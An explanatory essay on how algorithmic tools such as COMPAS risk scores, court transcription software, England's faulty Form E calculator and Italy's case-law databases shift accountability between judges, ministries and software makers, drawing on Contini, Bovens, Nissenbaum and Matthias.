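# Non-accountable AI in courts: how algorithmic tools shift accountability between judges and technology

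## What accountability means for a judge and for a machine

An American judge sentencing a defendant may have a COMPAS risk score in the file. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. The company that sells it has not published the formula, so nobody in the courtroom can work out how the defendant's record and questionnaire answers produced the score. The judge weighs the score along with everything else and signs the sentence.

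Courts also use software to transcribe hearings, find case law and draft orders. Socio-legal researchers call such a tool "non-accountable" when its users cannot find out why it produced a given output. Much of this research comes from Francesco Contini, of Italy's National Research Council, and his colleagues. In *AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings*, Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna (2024) argue that these tools take over part of the judge's work while the judge alone remains answerable for the result, and that this is acceptable in a court only where the judge can check the output. Much of this depends on what "accountable" means, and the word has at least two meanings in the literature.

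### Two definitions

Contini and colleagues take their definition of accountability from Herbert Simon, the American theorist of organisations, and his co-authors, who used the term for all the "methods, procedures and forces" that determine which values, and whose, an official's decisions express. This covers a statute, an appeal court, a habit among the clerks of one courthouse, and a drop-down menu that limits a judge to four kinds of order. Simon had officials in mind and counted courts among the forces that kept them in line, but Contini and colleagues apply the definition to the courts themselves. Its breadth suits them because it includes software. A program that ranks precedents helps determine which values a judgment expresses, whether or not anyone intended it to.

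Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted a narrower definition of accountability because he thought the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions". *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, the party owed the account. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these parts must be present, though the consequences need only be possible. Bovens avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but still gets results. He also counts the blocking or amending of the actor's decision by a forum as a consequence, and this is the usual one for judges.

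By Bovens's test, much of what Simon counted as accountability is control. A sentencing statute, for example, steers the judge beforehand without anyone having to explain anything. Contini and colleagues in effect keep both ideas. They describe accountability as having two channels, one that puts the proper values into decisions and one that lets somebody check whether the decisions reflect those values. They also add to Simon's definition a duty to inform a third party and justify oneself, which covers most of the relationship Bovens describes.

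The choice of definition matters for a machine. Software can easily be one of Simon's forces, but it cannot be Bovens's actor because it has no duty to justify itself and nothing to lose. Strictly speaking, then, no machine is accountable, however simple or open. People who call a system accountable mean either that somebody can give an account of what it did or that the system deserves praise. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens separates accountability as a mechanism from accountability as a virtue, and a ministry that describes its new software as accountable may mean only the virtue.

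### To whom a judge answers

Judges fit Bovens's accountability relation with some gaps, most of which come from judicial independence. Independence means judges decide cases on the evidence and the law, free from pressure by governments, litigants, the media or other judges.

A judge accounts for a decision in the written judgment by setting out the facts, the law and the reasoning that connects them. The parties, a higher court and any other reader can hold the judge to those reasons. But no minister or disappointed litigant can call the judge in afterwards to explain further, and deliberations stay confidential. As Contini and colleagues point out, readers therefore cannot tell how far a judge relied on a software tool unless the judgment mentions it.

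Appeal comes closest to full accountability, because the higher court tests the judge's reasons and can overturn the result. A reversal changes the decision but hardly affects the judge personally, because judges who could lose salary or office over a reversal would soon lose their independence. An appeal also needs a party willing to bring it and an error that shows in the record.

Disciplinary bodies can hold judges personally accountable. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, notes that judges undergo periodic evaluation, must declare conflicts of interest and can lose their posts for misconduct. In principle, judicial independence protects judges from discipline over the content of their rulings, because a council that could punish an unwelcome interpretation would soon be deciding the cases itself. The line between conduct and content is not always clear. Saxena (2026),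 in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*, reports a talk at Stanford in which Judge Yvonne Campos of San Diego described a recent California appeal. The appellate court had reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the citations that the parties had submitted, and Campos took the ruling as a warning that signing unchecked AI-generated work is grounds for discipline. Failing to check citations is a matter of conduct, but those citations were also the legal basis of the order.

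Public hearings make the public a weak forum. People can watch and newspapers can criticise, but Bovens doubts that such arrangements amount to full accountability, because the public often cannot pass formal judgement or impose consequences. For judges this limit is deliberate, except in places such as the American states that elect them.

Immunity from suit also limits a judge's accountability, since a litigant harmed by a judge's mistake in court generally cannot claim damages from the judge. Popotas derives this immunity from independence too. It does not affect the duty to give reasons, the public hearing or the appeal, and a disciplinary body can still act. Popotas is wary of loosening the immunity for judges who work with AI, because a judge who fears a lawsuit may find it safest to follow the machine's recommendation.

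Court managers want a different sort of account. Contini and Mohr's *Reconciling independence and accountability in judicial systems* contrasts legal accountability, which looks at whether the law was properly applied in a single case, with managerial accountability, which looks at total activity, output and spending. A tool that saves every judge an hour a day but gets one prisoner's release date wrong will look excellent in the totals, and that prisoner needs legal accountability.

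Contini and colleagues use Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights as their standard. It entitles everyone to a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, both in disputes over civil rights and obligations and on any criminal charge. Courts must pronounce judgment publicly, although they may exclude the press and public from a trial for reasons such as national security or the protection of children. The article does not explicitly require courts to give reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights derived that duty from the right to a fair hearing.

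Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives a similar guarantee, which has already come up in a case about court software. In the Rowicz case, a Warsaw court asked the EU's Court of Justice about the executive-controlled program that assigns cases to Polish judges. Advocate General Spielmann gave the Court a non-binding opinion on 19 March 2026. As Popotas summarises it, EU law permits random allocation with no human intervention, provided that safeguards prevent arbitrary use and interference, but it does not permit rules that let someone take a case away from a judge and reassign it without criteria or reasons.

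### Four neighbouring words

Responsibility concerns who had a task or who was at fault, and it exists whether or not anybody asks. A clerk who types the wrong release date into an order is responsible for the mistake, but the judge who signed the order has to answer for it on appeal.

Software increases the number of people who could be responsible for a failure. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum listed this problem of "many hands" among four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. The others were the excuse that bugs are unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and licence terms that let firms own software but disclaim liability for its failures. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits all four for machine learning and concludes that they have grown.

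Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. A man who spends an extra month in custody because of a judge's error can appeal, and in some countries he can claim money from the state, but he cannot normally sue the judge. For courts, it seems worth distinguishing liability from accountability, because immunity removes the judge's liability but leaves much of the judge's accountability in place. *Accountability and ethics* (Dubnick, 2003) instead treats liability as one of four forms of accountability, alongside answerability, blameworthiness and attributability.

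Transparency means that information is open to view. A court could publish the complete source code of its case-allocation program without anyone having a duty to answer questions about it. Bovens regards transparency as a prerequisite for accountability but not as accountability itself, because transparency does not require any particular forum to scrutinise the information.

A system is explainable if someone can state what produced a particular output. Suppose a score sheet shows that two earlier convictions added four points to a defendant's total. That explains the score, but it doesn't justify giving convictions so much weight or keeping this defendant in jail because of them. A judge must provide that justification too.

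### When a system is non-accountable

A non-accountable system is a tool whose users cannot establish why it gave an output, or whether an error lies in its design, data or use. Most older court software does not fit this description. If a case management system, which tracks files and deadlines, sends a summons to the wrong address, the staff can look up whether a clerk mistyped it, the register was out of date or the program read the wrong field, so the right person can answer for the error. For this reason, Contini and colleagues give case management as their example of automation that raises no accountability problem. A judge who thinks a risk score looks too high has no comparable way to trace the cause.

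The definition does not mention artificial intelligence, and even a simple formula can be non-accountable if its weights are secret. Suppose a score adds *a* points for each earlier conviction, *b* points if the defendant is under 25 and *c* points if the defendant has no job. A judge who knows that *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 can recompute the score of an unemployed 22-year-old with two convictions: 2 × 2 + 3 + 1 = 8. If the vendor keeps the weights secret, the judge has one equation, 2*a* + *b* + *c* = 8, with three unknowns. Many combinations fit it, including one in which convictions add nothing and being under 25 adds seven points. If someone entered three convictions by mistake, the judge would see a score of 10 and could not tell whether it came from a typing error or a harsh formula.

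COMPAS may be an example of non-accountable AI. Jackson and Mendoza, researchers at the company behind it, wrote in 2020 that it uses ordinary statistics such as regression, not machine learning, and that the agencies using it have full access to the variables and the scoring. Contini and colleagues answer that outside researchers still cannot agree on whether COMPAS is AI, which suggests that it is not very open. They also doubt that a judge without statistical training could interpret it. Both sides could be right. The company's statisticians may be able to account for every point of a score that the judge cannot interpret, so it always makes sense to ask for whom a system is non-accountable.

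Contini and colleagues are not quite consistent in how they use "accountable". At one point they define an accountable technology as one where it is possible to assess the correctness of the output or of the process. Transcription software would meet that definition, since anyone who heard the sentence can see whether the text matches it. Yet they call it non-accountable throughout, and they have to, because their main claim is that courts can safely use some non-accountable tools. The inconsistency disappears if the label refers only to whether the causes of an output can be assessed, because a judge may well be able to see that a transcript is wrong without knowing why.

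### The tools, and how many judges use them

Contini and colleagues use three kinds of tool as test cases. Judges in many Italian courts dictate the minutes of hearings to transcription software. Legal analytics extracts, classifies and compares information from large numbers of judgments, as the German project Smart Sentencing does for criminal penalties. Risk scores, such as those from COMPAS or its Catalan counterpart RisCanvi, use the records of similar people to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend or abscond. Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, are a fourth kind of tool and can write a research memo or a draft order on request.

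The best figures on use are for language models. At the same Stanford event, the law professor Harry Surden said that over 60 percent of US federal judges had used AI at least once in their work. Saxena's report gives no source for the number, but it matches a survey published a few weeks earlier. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) e-mailed a questionnaire in December 2025 to a random sample of 502 judges from a population of 1,738, stratified by type of court. They asked how often the judges used each of twelve products, including ChatGPT and the AI research functions of the legal database Westlaw. Of the 112 who answered, 61.6 percent had used at least one for judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily.

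"Over 60 percent" is the high estimate from these answers. On another question, 51 percent ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen judges who had just reported using one of the products. With 112 replies, the headline figure has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The 390 judges who did not reply are a bigger concern, because interest in AI, or embarrassment about it, may well have determined who replied.

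The judges used these products most often for legal research (30.0 percent) and document review (15.5 percent). Two judges, or 1.8 percent, said that they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, and the same share used it to "make decisions". Judges reported somewhat higher use by others in their chambers, including 39.8 percent for legal research, and a few wrote that they did not know what their clerks did. About a quarter had no official policy on AI use. A judge in that position could sign a draft without knowing that a language model was used to prepare it.

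These numbers don't cover the use of risk scores, because none of the twelve products listed produces them. A judge who reads COMPAS scores every day but uses none of the listed products counts as never having used AI.

The evidence is thinner elsewhere. Contini and colleagues describe uptake in courts as low, based on European judiciaries' 2023 replies to a Council of Europe questionnaire. Popotas writes that by July 2025 Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges, was reporting that many judges already used AI tools, often ad hoc. Campos describes a survey of 135 American state court judges in San Diego County. Between 10 and 12 percent responded, and most were unwilling to discuss their use of AI.

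## How software takes over part of a court's work

A clerk who types a summons picks the address and the date. When a case management system fills in the summons from the register and sends it, the clerk no longer picks either, although the law on summonses has stayed the same. Contini and colleagues describe such changes with actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour helped to develop. Researchers who use this theory study the people, rules and artefacts that carry out a task as one unit, the actor-network, and look at how each changes what the others do.

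"Agency" in this theory means only the capacity to make such a change and doesn't imply a mind or intention. A speed bump has agency because it makes drivers slow down, even those who ignore speed limits. Contini and colleagues call humans "agents" and non-humans "actants", and they count law among the actants. They draw on Latour and on Barbara Czarniawska and Bernward Joerges, who study organisations, for the view that action comes out of the interplay between agents and actants.

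A new piece of software can change how everyone involved in a court case works, including people who never asked for it. Suppose a court opens an online portal and a regulation makes it the only way to file documents. Lawyers now have to scan and upload their documents, clerks stop stamping paper, and judges read the file on a screen. The regulation also changes which documents count legally. Contini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Humans, Law and Technology Interactions*, points out that under such a rule a document sent by e-mail does not exist as far as the case is concerned.

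Contini and the organisation theorist Giovan Francesco Lanzara had earlier described this as a transfer of agency from formal rules and office routines to technological systems. Law influences people by stating what they may and may not do, while technology does so by laying out the steps of a task or carrying out the task itself.

### From a rule to a program

English divorce law offers a small example of this transfer. Nobody may apply for a divorce until they have been married for a year. The Ministry of Justice's *Online Divorce Applications* (2024), a letter to a parliamentary committee, explains that the 2019 digital service included a check to stop people from applying too early.

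To build such a check, designers first have to settle what the rule means, such as whether a couple who married on 1 June 2022 may apply on 1 June 2023 or only on the day after. A clerk who is unsure can ask a judge about the couple at the counter, but a programmer needs an answer for every couple in advance. The programmer writes that answer as a comparison of two dates, and the website then accepts or refuses each application without anybody reading the statute again. Even a rule this short can cause trouble. The ministry wrote its letter because of a technical error in online applications that involved the one-year bar.

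Writing a rule into software in this way is called inscription, and Contini describes the result as a "pre-packed" interpretation of the law. Delegation is handing the work over to the program. Someone has to interpret a statute and supervise compliance with it, but the program makes both unnecessary, because an applicant cannot get past the page with a date it rejects. So whoever wrote the check has in practice interpreted the statute. Contini asks what part judges and lawyers should have in that interpretation, and how to ensure that it matches the statute and the case law. He notes that superior courts have already ruled against the interpretations built into some systems.

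Courts delegate work to software in two ways. In automation, the software does something a person used to do, such as drafting the summons. In guidance, a person still acts, but the software shows what to do, when and how. In Italy, clerks, lawyers and judges have to use a platform for civil cases that the Ministry of Justice owns. The platform automatically serves documents, records events and compiles statistics. It also guides users with task lists, fixed procedural tracks, deadlines and priorities.

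Guidance is easier to overlook because the judge still takes every step. Italian courts, and even individual judges, used to apply the same code of procedure in their own ways. Contini reports that the platform, which took more than fifteen years to build, has standardised these practices. A step that the code allows is now easy to take only if the developers provided for it. *Double normalization*, which compares the Italian platform with those of the EU's Court of Justice and the Netherlands, concludes that such platforms constrain judges and lawyers more strongly than the law does.

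That seems too strong as a general statement. Contini says that working against a system can be impossible or can just take extra time and effort, and a judge who finds no menu option for an order may still be able to write it out by hand. But people argue with programs less than with officials. Lanzara, whom Contini quotes, wrote that compliance through technology "appears to be more objective or at least less questionable than formal authority". A lawyer is more likely to dispute a clerk's reading of a deadline than a deadline shown on a screen, because the one on the screen looks like a fact.

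### Why ordinary software can be checked

Contini adds two notions from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. The first, functional simplification, means that designers select one part of the world and rebuild it as a limited set of causes and effects. A national system cannot accommodate every local habit, so the designers choose one procedure, one set of data and one order of steps. The result can still be complicated, but it is "simplified" because it leaves out everything outside the chosen set.

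Closure means protecting the chosen sequence from anything the designers did not foresee. England's online service for money claims limits how many characters a claimant can use to describe the case. The Spanish and Italian platforms limit the size of the files lawyers may upload. A claimant with an unusually complicated case has to shorten the account to fit the limits.

These restrictions annoy users, but they also make it possible to check the system. An official can compare a fixed sequence of steps with the code of procedure. The result also holds for the next case, because the program does the same thing every time, which a clerk may not. An error in the program affects everyone who used the same version in the same way, so staff can look for it. Contini thinks this no longer works when AI software keeps changing after its approval.

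Approval matters because some court technology, such as registers, electronic forms and filing portals, has legal effects. Ministerial decrees once specified what a paper court register had to record and even how the book had to look. Today a ministry, a judicial council or a court president authorises the software, and a document filed through it changes the state of the case. By contrast, nobody needs permission to write a judgment with a particular pen or keyboard, since the judgment is valid once it has the right form and signature.

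According to Contini, authorisation also certifies that the designers have written the law into the software correctly. It ought to, but it may not. A ministry's approval can give a form legal effect, but it cannot make the form's arithmetic correct.

### The divorce form that could not subtract

People in England and Wales who divorce and need a court to settle their finances disclose what they own and owe on Form E. The courts service offered the form online with a built-in calculator, some versions of which failed to deduct certain debts. For example, a husband with £400,000 in property and savings and £150,000 in debts is worth £250,000. If the calculator skips £50,000 of the debts, the form shows £300,000, and the court may think he can afford to pay his wife more than he can.

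Contini chose the case because the technology is simple. The form is functionally simplified because it collects only some of what a couple might consider relevant. It is closed because users cannot change the formula. The courts service had also endorsed it for use in these proceedings.

The ministry learned of the fault on 10 December 2015 and put a corrected form online four days later, but did not at first realise the extent of the problem. *Family Justice* (Vara, 2016), a minister's statement to Parliament, gives the results of the investigation that followed. The faulty formula had been online from April 2011 to January 2012 and again from April 2014 to mid-December 2015. Court staff checked all 36,527 cases with a Form E from those periods and found a wrong total in 3,638, or 10 percent. Of these, 1,403 were still open, and staff flagged them so that the courts could avoid carrying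 the error into their final orders. The other 2,235 had closed. The ministry wrote to the parties in those cases to say that they could apply, free of charge, to change or cancel the order. Family Law's *New forms D650 and D651 to tackle HMCTS errors* describes the two forms created for these applications.

In *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, justice secretary Michael Gove reported that officials looking for the cause of the error had found the same fault in a second calculator, in an old version of a related form, E1. A search of 459 cases found three wrong totals. This is an example of closure, because the calculators repeated one mistake exactly and staff could therefore search old files for it.

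The error in Form E went unnoticed for two periods totalling about two and a half years, not the 18 months that Contini reports. The ministry left the parties to decide whether to reopen closed cases, although Contini writes that these had to be reopened. Vara stressed that a wrong total did not necessarily affect the outcome, because Form E comes early in a case and the parties often dispute or replace its figures. Neither he nor Contini says how many orders came out wrong.

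Contini explains why the error went unnoticed for so long by comparing the users of an official form to drivers, who watch the road and take the engine for granted. Specialists may have been less trusting. In the New Law Journal's *Divorce form E* (2015), Kim Beatson, the head of family law at a London firm, said that family practitioners tend not to use the ministry's version, which would fit with the 90 percent of files that had no such error. If she is right, the error probably affected mainly people without a specialist lawyer, who had good reason to trust an official form. Another solicitor, Tony Roe, told the Law Gazette that the wider implications, which the ministry had been slow to recognise, were "obvious to specialist family lawyers".

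*The Elusive Mediation between Law and Technology* (2018) describes "undetectable errors", which may lie in the technical black box or in the organisational arrangements around it. The error in Form E was detectable, since anyone could have redone the subtraction by hand. The formula was wrong, but the mistake lasted because apparently nobody was responsible for rechecking the figures. As part of its remedy, the ministry disabled the calculator while it reconsidered the form, so people went back to doing the subtraction themselves.

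### The database that the ministry switched off

The Italian case concerns control over a working system. According to the Università di Firenze's *Linee guida per l'anonimizzazione dei provvedimenti giurisdizionali* (2023), the national archive of case law held civil decisions that trial and appeal court judges had chosen to publish. Judges uploaded them through the civil platform, where they could submit the full text or ask for anonymisation.

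In March 2018 the ministry suspended the archive, citing only "systems updates" in its notice. Contini writes that the ministry consulted nobody, and that leaks pointed to a data protection breach in which some decisions had gone online with people's names in them. Judges and bar associations protested. In late June the ministry announced that the archive would reopen on 9 July.

Accounts differ on what the shutdown blocked and for whom. Contini says the ministry stopped uploads as well as access. The lawyers behind a free website on company law, who relied on the archive, later told a court that the suspension affected lawyers and other outside users but not judges. They had sued after the ministry did not reply to their request for access to documents. Franca (2026) notes in *Le banche dati giurisprudenziali* that the court never ruled on whether the shutdown was lawful, because the ministry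 restored the service during the case.

Contini concludes from the episode that whoever owns the software can become a co-owner, or even the owner, of the judicial procedure. He reads Italy's Privacy Code as letting the judge decide whether to publish a judgment and requiring the ministry to put it online. By switching off the archive, the executive took over a decision that belonged to the judiciary.

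A later dispute allows a test of that reading. In December 2023 the ministry permanently closed the old archive and opened two new databases, one with full texts for judges and one for the public. Ministero della Giustizia (2023) reported that the public database held about 3.5 million civil decisions since 2016. The software had removed the parties' names from all of them, and often dates too, including the dates of the judgments. The same lawyers sued again, and this time TAR Lazio (2025), the regional administrative court in Rome, gave judgment.

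The court held that the ministry could close the archive, since running two similar databases would waste money, but could not anonymise everything. Under Article 52 of the Privacy Code, the judge decides whether to remove a party's name, either at the party's request or on the judge's own initiative. The exceptions are family cases and those involving minors, where the statute requires removal. A database manager who removes every name makes that decision in the judge's place. The court also found the policy illogical, because the ministry had given commercial publishers access to the full texts, which they could republish.

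This supports only part of Contini's argument. The executive may decide whether an archive exists, but it may not use the archive's settings to make a decision that the law gives to judges. The second dispute illustrates inscription better than the shutdown does. The parties disagreed about a clause under which publishing judgments in full "is permitted". The ministry took this to mean that the database manager could choose, and it built the database on that reading, which governed millions of decisions for sixteen months until a court rejected it. Franca approves of the ruling but wonders whether EU data protection law might still call for removing details that no reader needs, such as tax numbers.

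### Actor or tool?

Calling software an actor does little to explain what happened with Form E. The form had a defect, people relied on it, and the defect misled them. Under actor-network theory, one could add that people stopped doing the sums because the form did them. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have checked how carefully people did the sums before.

The word "tool" fits the Italian platform less well, because a tool normally serves its user's purposes, while the platform makes judges follow a procedure that many of them did not choose. One could call it a rule instead. Contini cites the American law professor Lawrence Lessig, who argued that software regulates people much as law does. On that view, inscription explains the platform's effect on judges, whether or not the program is an actor.

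Talk of technological agency can also hide the people involved. It was officials who closed the archive in 2018, and they could do so because the ministry owned it. McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, tries to account for both the software's influence and the people behind it. She calls legal software an "engine of influence" because even a system that only suggests or flags things affects a lawyer's train of thought, and a machine's first draft has some effect on the final document. She also calls such systems "seats of power" because engineers, publishers and funders have made choices about data and design that judges may never see.

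The first half of McBride's argument is the best case for calling software an "actor". A judge is free to ignore the order of search results but will probably read the top three cases first. The software therefore influences the judge, while the word "tool" suggests that influence runs only from the user to the software. One can accept this argument without believing that the software wants anything.

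Actor-network theory is much weaker at identifying who ought to answer for a mistake. It can be used to list everything that contributed to a wrong total on Form E (the formula, the official seal, the programmer, the trusting spouse, the busy judge), but not to determine which of them owes anyone an explanation. A careless reading could even encourage people to blame the computer, a habit Nissenbaum warned about. Contini and colleagues avoid this by taking their standard from outside the theory, mainly from the right to a fair trial. They use the theory to trace where a task has gone, then turn to the law to decide who should answer for it. This approach is reasonable, but it means that their conclusions about judges' accountability cannot rest on the theory alone.

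Besides the calculator fault, Gove's letter reports that staff in Greater Manchester had mishandled 52 arrest warrants by ignoring the proper procedure, and that managers had taken action against everyone they identified as responsible. For the calculator fault, Gove expressed regret and offered a free application to the court, but he named no responsible person or team. Actor-network theory helps to explain the difference. Each warrant had its own clerk, while somebody had written the faulty formula years earlier and thousands of people had then used it in good faith. Ministers still had to explain the failure to Parliament because constitutional practice required it.

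Italy has since tried to settle part of the question by statute. *Ia, banche dati giurisprudenziali, anonimizzazione e tutela del dato* (Iannone, 2026) summarises Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025, which reserves to judges every decision on the meaning of the law, the facts, the evidence and the orders to make. The ministry regulates the use of AI for organising services and simplifying judicial work and, for a transitional period, identifies the authorised systems. But a ministry can settle a legal question in the course of simplifying work, as it did when it removed the names from 3.5 million judgments.

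## The claim that judges stay accountable for what machines do

When Form E and the Italian archive went wrong, people could demand an explanation from the ministries that owned them, but transcription software has no such owner. When an Italian judge dictates the minutes of a hearing, the program may drop the word "not" from a witness's answer. If the judge signs the minutes without noticing, the judge is accountable for the mistake. Contini thinks it would be hard to prove the developer at fault for one wrong expression in a text that a judge has approved.

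The argument that he and his co-authors build on such cases has four steps:

1. The tool performs part of the judicial task, such as writing down what a witness said or estimating whether a defendant will reoffend.
2. Nobody can call the tool to account, and nobody calls its maker.
3. The law still requires someone to answer for the result.
4. So the judge answers for work that the judge did not do.

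Contini and colleagues call this state "decoupling" because the machine performs the task while the human user remains accountable for it. They object to it only when the judge cannot check the output, as with a risk score.

Even if neither the tool nor its maker is accountable, the law could hold someone else accountable, such as the court administration that bought the tool. The argument therefore also needs the premise that no such body is accountable. Contini supplies this premise for risk scores in the United States, where he reports that court administrations offer judges tools like COMPAS without specific legal authorisation. Federal agencies and a national body for state courts have backed reports recommending such tools, but a recommendation does not make anyone accountable for a score.

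### When the owner answers as well

Contini and colleagues' main counterexample is Sentenze Web, the public database of Italy's Court of Cassation. The court's documentation centre labels each judgment by type of case, kind of decision, chamber and year. Users filter by these labels or search for words, and the program lists whatever matches. If the database left out judgments that depart from the prevailing view, the court would have to answer for the omission. A judge who searches for the wrong year or misreads the results is accountable for the mistake. The search for precedents has moved from the library to the database, but the court and the judge remain accountable for it.

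This division works only if somebody can tell whether a person caused an error or the machine malfunctioned. Contini (2021) set that as the test for ordinary court technology in *AI based forecast in judicial proceedings*, a talk for a European Commission webinar. If nobody can tell, whoever signed the document remains accountable for the error.

In the same talk he called what happens with AI an "accountability transfer", and his article of the year before describes a "silent" transfer from developers to users. In decoupling, accountability stays where it was and the work moves. The two terms sound like opposites because they have different starting points. "Transfer" describes a change from court software for which a ministry would answer, while "decoupling" describes a change from a judge who does the whole job unaided. For transcription, "decoupling" seems the better word, because software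 firms never answered for a court's minutes and so had no accountability to transfer.

### From self-learning code to anything a judge cannot check

Contini's explanation for the transfer has also changed. In 2020 he attributed it to self-learning. A ministry can answer for an ordinary program because the program changes only when the ministry authorises it. AI, as Contini then described it, keeps rewriting itself through use, so a court could end up using a version that nobody had approved. He considered having an independent body certify such systems but thought the certificate would be "ephemeral", because it would describe an older version than the one in use. He concluded that accountability therefore passed to the users.

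Contini's main example, COMPAS, did not fit this explanation. He wrote that COMPAS and similar programs mostly use machine learning, but researchers at the company behind COMPAS said in the same year that it uses ordinary statistics. A regression formula gives each factor a fixed weight and does not change by itself. Near the end of the article, Contini conceded that a stable regression formula would raise the same problems for judges, and if so, self-learning cannot be their cause.

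In their 2024 article, Contini and colleagues accept that the judge ends up solely accountable whether or not the technology is AI. They describe RisCanvi, the Catalan risk tool, as classical statistics, and mention that the prison administration tried machine learning and found no significant improvement. The people who use RisCanvi still cannot work out how it reaches a rating. This version of the argument depends on whether a judge can check the tool.

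They also quote the EU AI Act, which defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes self-learning optional, so the Act can cover systems that never change once they are in use.

The older argument survives in the article's discussion of Smart Sentencing, the German project. A judge uploads a judgment, the program proposes a classification, and the judge confirms or corrects it. These corrections feed back into the algorithm. A judge can therefore answer for the labels on his or her own judgments, but not for how the algorithm changes from day to day, since that depends on what every other judge has confirmed, perhaps without checking. Yet a judge who consults the system before passing sentence still answers for the sentence. The system is a good example of code that drifts, but the article says only that German courts may come to use it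 generally later.

### What freezing the software would fix

Many AI models do not learn while people use them. Their developers train them, test them and release a version that stays the same until the supplier replaces it. Language models mostly work this way too, so a conversation with a chatbot does not alter the underlying model. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) already contrasted ordinary neural networks, which finish training before anyone uses them, with reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error during use.

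A fixed model changes only when the supplier issues an update, and the effects of an update can be hard to predict. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, training the same design on the same data, but with the examples in a different order, can produce a model that behaves differently. A court that approved version 4 therefore cannot assume that version 5 is much the same, even if the supplier calls the update minor.

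A court could require frozen versions and log the version number, inputs, settings and output of every use. Its judges would then use the program that the court authorised, and a certificate would remain valid until the next update. If a clerk entered three convictions for a defendant who has two, an expert could run the case again with the right number. If the score fell, the clerk's error had raised it. If it stayed the same and still looked wrong, the expert would examine the formula next. Freezing and logging would therefore let experts separate human error from machine error, as Contini's test for court technology requires.

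A frozen program can still go out of date. RisCanvi's designers first identified its risk factors from the records of about 600 inmates between 2003 and 2008. If the prison population changes, which statisticians call distribution shift, the same formula may become less accurate. This is one reason to keep updating such tools, which then have to be approved again. RisCanvi has gone through three versions since 2010.

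Logs also do little to help the judge during the hearing. They help whoever investigates afterwards, if somebody suspects a mistake and can pay for an expert. A judge with a score of 8 in the file and an hour for the hearing is no better able to tell whether the score should have been 6. The frozen-version objection therefore refutes the 2020 argument but leaves the 2024 one largely intact. It also weakens the premise that nobody calls the maker, because a log is evidence of what the maker's product did.

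### Why the maker is seldom called

Since no machine can answer for itself, the premise about accountability depends on the claim that nobody asks the maker to answer for it either. Nissenbaum's four barriers to accountability help explain why nobody does.

A risk score is a clear example of "many hands". A company wrote the questionnaire and set the weights, a probation officer filled in the answers, and a court administration decided to give the result to judges. When a score is badly wrong, each can blame the others. Language models involve even more parties, because one firm may train a general model and another may adapt it for lawyers.

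Nissenbaum's second barrier was the habit of treating bugs as a fact of life. Statistical tools strengthen this excuse, because even a well-made one gets some cases wrong. Suppose a supplier states that 60 in every 100 defendants whom its tool rates "high risk" will reoffend. If 60 do, the tool has performed as promised, and none of the other 40 can point to a malfunction, even though they may have spent longer in custody because of their rating. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* makes the same point about a program that detects tumours with 94 percent accuracy. Its engineers can dismiss each missed tumour as part of the expected 6 percent, although people chose to accept that margin.

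The third barrier is blaming the computer, and the same paper adds that manufacturers also blame the user. Its example is Tesla, whose driver-assistance feature Autopilot has been involved in accidents. This tactic may be especially convenient in courts, where the judge has the last word by law. The company behind COMPAS advertises it as a way to "inform decisions", and a supplier that only informs a decision can say that somebody else made it.

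The last barrier is ownership without liability. Some firms disclaim responsibility in their licences and also cite trade secrets to keep independent auditors out, which makes it harder to prove that they did anything wrong.

People created these barriers and could remove them. The paper treats tracing a harm back through a chain of developers as a solvable technical problem. It seems fair, then, to read the premise as describing what usually happens. Makers do sometimes have to explain themselves. For example, after the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against black defendants, its maker publicly defended it, arguing that different measures of fairness are incompatible and that the tool met one of them.

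That defence concerned how the tool treats thousands of people, which is where the usual division of accountability between owner and user fails. When Form E gave a wrong total, the error was in that particular case, and the ministry could admit it and offer a remedy. Contini and colleagues observe that checks on a risk tool take place at the agency or the supplier and cover groups of offenders. The supplier can answer for the tool's overall record, but a defendant wants to know about one score, and only the judge is obliged to answer for its use in that case.

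### Gaps and crumple zones

Decoupling is easy to confuse with the responsibility gap, Matthias's term for cases where nobody can fairly be blamed. He starts from the usual rule that the operator is responsible for the consequences if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does not. A man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The rule is fair because the operator can learn from the manual what to expect and so has control.

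Machines that keep learning while in use challenge this rule. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, and nobody in the building set it to skip the 34th floor. Matthias holds that people deserve blame only for what they can control, so he finds nobody to blame. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a later book chapter, replies that autonomous systems need not create such a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

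In court, the law already makes the judge accountable, but Matthias's condition raises the question of whether that is fair. If blame requires control, a judge who had no way to detect a wrong score does not deserve blame for it. The judge can still owe the parties reasons, and a higher court can still overturn the sentence, since neither depends on the judge being at fault. This may explain an apparent contradiction in the 2020 article, where Contini says that judges are accountable for decisions based on risk scores and later that they "cannot be accountable" for using them. He presumably means that the law makes judges answer for these decisions even though they lack what they would need to answer properly.

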